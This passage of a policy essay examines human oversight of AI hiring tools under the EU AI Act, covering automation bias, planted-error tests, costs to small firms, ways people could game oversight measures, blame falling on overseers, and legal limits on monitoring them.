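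Proving a breach would be difficult. A single wrong decision doesn't establish automation bias, because anyone can miss an error, and recreating the whole process after a complaint would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on expert psychologists, who could review the working conditions and check the time stamps on decisions for signs of inattention. Time stamps would be most convincing if they showed that decisions were made too quickly for anyone to have read the files.

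A standardised test of automation bias might make such cases cheaper, but Laux and Ruschemeier are cautious about this too. They point to the Implicit Association Test, which measures unconscious associations. Psychologists still dispute how well it predicts discriminatory behaviour, which limits its value as evidence in court. The same caution should apply when an employer offers good workload scores as proof of effective oversight, because those scores only weakly predict missed errors.

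Their main proposal is that harmonised standards refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, including biases other than automation bias. Employers would then have to update their safeguards as the evidence changed. This could prevent a standard from locking in a remedy that later turns out not to work. In the heart-sound trial, for example, making physicians judge first did not improve their performance. But the research often conflicts, and a general reference to it wouldn't tell an employer what to do.

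Laux and Ruschemeier say the "gold standard" could be to test every oversight arrangement for automation bias, but they expect lawmakers and standards bodies to find this too expensive. They suggest instead a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists have verified. This would be better than a checklist drawn only from the wording of Article 14, but regulators still wouldn't know whether a remedy that worked in a laboratory was working for the hiring manager.

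In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that before a public agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using it and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. He also argues that the public should then be able to review the agency's justification and evidence. Green worries that untested human oversight makes a flawed system look safe and shifts responsibility from the institution to the person overseeing the algorithm.

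*AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion article written for The Parliament Magazine while the Act was still a proposal, took a similar position. It called for compulsory randomised trials of human oversight as part of the conformity assessment, which a high-risk system must pass before it goes on the market. It argued that if overseers couldn't prevent a system's biases, nobody should use it in that form. The final Act contains no such requirement. For hiring tools, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, so even a compulsory trial would need some independent check.

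The best argument for putting the burden on institutions is that only they can collect the evidence. An employer can plant errors and count how many its managers catch. A rejected applicant sees one decision, usually without the reasons, and can't tell whether the manager misses one error in a hundred or nearly all of them.

Green's approach could lead to more errors. Suppose managers working alone misjudge 10% of applicants, while a tool misjudges 1% and nobody can show that human oversight improves on it. Rejecting the tool for lack of proven oversight would leave more applicants misjudged. The employer should instead have to justify the tool on its own accuracy and fairness, without counting the manager as a safeguard. Evidence gathered before adoption becomes less reliable as people get used to the system, so the employer would also need to repeat the test.

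### The cost to small firms

Langer and colleagues worry that small businesses without a compliance department will suffer most from unclear rules, and may avoid AI as a result. A compulsory test could add to the problem. If a firm has 500 applicants a year and its tool gets 1% of scores wrong, it would have about five real errors a year. A test that planted 59 errors would give the manager almost 12 times as many invented errors as real ones.

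The provider could run a pooled test instead. If 20 small customers each agreed to have three errors planted, the provider would have 60 results, enough for a rough estimate of how often overseers using its tool catch errors. The test could reveal a dashboard that hides mistakes, though it wouldn't measure any one manager's catch rate. A regulator could require a pooled test from every provider and separate tests only from employers with many applicants. The AI Act requires oversight measures to be proportionate to the risks, so this rule would fit its approach.

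Any costly duty also gives providers a reason to argue that it doesn't apply to them. Laux and Ruschemeier note that the Act exempts some systems in the Annex III areas from the high-risk rules, including some that only support a human assessment. Providers decide for themselves whether their systems qualify, and automation bias could give a "supporting" system much more influence than they admit.

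### How people could game the measures

An override quota would be the easiest target to game. Suppose a regulator expected managers to reject at least 10% of a tool's scores. The hiring manager could meet the quota by rejecting the scores for 40 of her 400 daily applications, chosen at random. If the tool had made four errors that day, she would catch 0.4 of them on average and reject nearly 40 correct scores.

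Employers can also push overseers the other way, toward accepting a system's output. EDPS describes Robodebt, an automated scheme that Australia used between 2016 and 2019 to recover supposed overpayments of welfare. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the debt notices, but performance targets rewarded volume over accuracy, and many employees processed notices without a proper review. In Poland, where an algorithm sorted job seekers into categories, some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. An inspector who read only the job descriptions would have missed this pressure, so it makes sense to ask for staff targets and bonus rules too.

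A minimum catch rate is a better requirement than an override quota, but it can also encourage people to reject correct outputs. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that providers may try to comply with Article 14 by encouraging people to overcorrect, for example by displaying doubts about the system's outputs. Suppose such a message raises the manager's catch rate from 80% to 95% only by making her more willing to reject scores. Her sensitivity would stay the same (a d′ of 2.49), but her false alarm rate would rise from 5% to 20%. Among 9,900 correct scores, she would reject 1,980 instead of 495. A rule on catch rates therefore needs to limit false alarms too.

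Employers could also choose errors that are easy to spot. The hidden defects in the coding experiment varied so much in difficulty that the choice of errors could decide whether an employer passes. An independent body could supply or approve the planted cases, as the UK's aviation regulator does for some libraries of fictional threats.

### Who takes the blame

If a test shows that the manager missed six of ten planted errors, her employer could use the result against her when a rejected applicant complains. EDPS warns against making overseers scapegoats and cites the researcher Madeleine Elish, who calls such people "moral crumple zones". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's comparison, the human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation.

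EDPS also describes the 2018 crash in Arizona in which a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian. The safety driver was watching a television show on her phone, but US accident investigators also found that Uber's design did not do enough to ensure she was supervising the car. The Parliament Magazine's article adds that the car alerted her only 0.2 seconds before the collision, too late for almost anyone to respond. If Uber had dealt only with the driver, the weakness in its design would have remained for the next one.

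Test results can clear an overseer of blame as well as implicate her. If all 15 managers in a group miss the same kinds of error, the problem is probably the dashboard or the training. If only one of them does, that manager may need help. Regulators should therefore ask first for results by team and by type of error, which are also more reliable than one person's score on a short test. For serious failures, EDPS recommends investigating the whole arrangement, including the number of alerts and the procedures for responding to them.

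### Monitoring the overseer

Sensors raise a separate legal problem. The AI Act prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers systems that use biometric data, such as facial expressions or a person's voice. The Act's introductory text says that "emotion" doesn't include physical states such as pain and fatigue, and gives the detection of fatigue in pilots and drivers as an example. The boundary matters for several of the measures an employer might use:

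| Measure | Likely position under the emotion ban |
|---|---|
| A camera and AI system that detect sleepiness | Allowed, because fatigue is a physical state |
| An AI system that infers frustration from the manager's face | Prohibited, unless it serves a medical or safety purpose |
| A questionnaire on which she rates her own frustration | Allowed, because no AI system infers it |
| An AI system that infers boredom from her eye movements | Uncertain, because boredom could count as an emotion or as a lack of attention |

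Even fatigue isn't always easy to classify. Langer and colleagues ask whether an employer would still be allowed to detect fatigue if it came from depression rather than lack of sleep. A camera can't distinguish the two causes, and an employer that tried to find the cause would intrude much further into the manager's life. The safety exception is unlikely to help with a hiring tool, since a tired recruiter doesn't physically endanger anyone.

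A measure that the emotion ban doesn't cover still has to comply with data protection law. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an employer needs a legal basis for collecting personal data, has to tell the manager what the data is for, and may collect only what is necessary for that purpose. Her consent would rarely be enough, because an employee can't easily refuse her employer. Recordings of her heartbeat or brain activity may also count as health data, which the GDPR protects more strictly.

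The necessity rule makes sensors hard to justify for this purpose. The EEG index described earlier was only weakly related to reaction times, and nobody had linked it to missed errors. A planted-error test measures the catch rate directly and doesn't require the employer to record anything about the manager's body. The results are still personal data if they include her name, but the employer can report them for a whole team, limit who sees individual scores, and delete those scores after any retraining.

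The AI Act may also apply to the monitoring itself, because Annex III covers AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. If the employer bought an AI tool to score the manager's vigilance, that tool could be a high-risk system too, and Article 14 would then require someone to oversee it.
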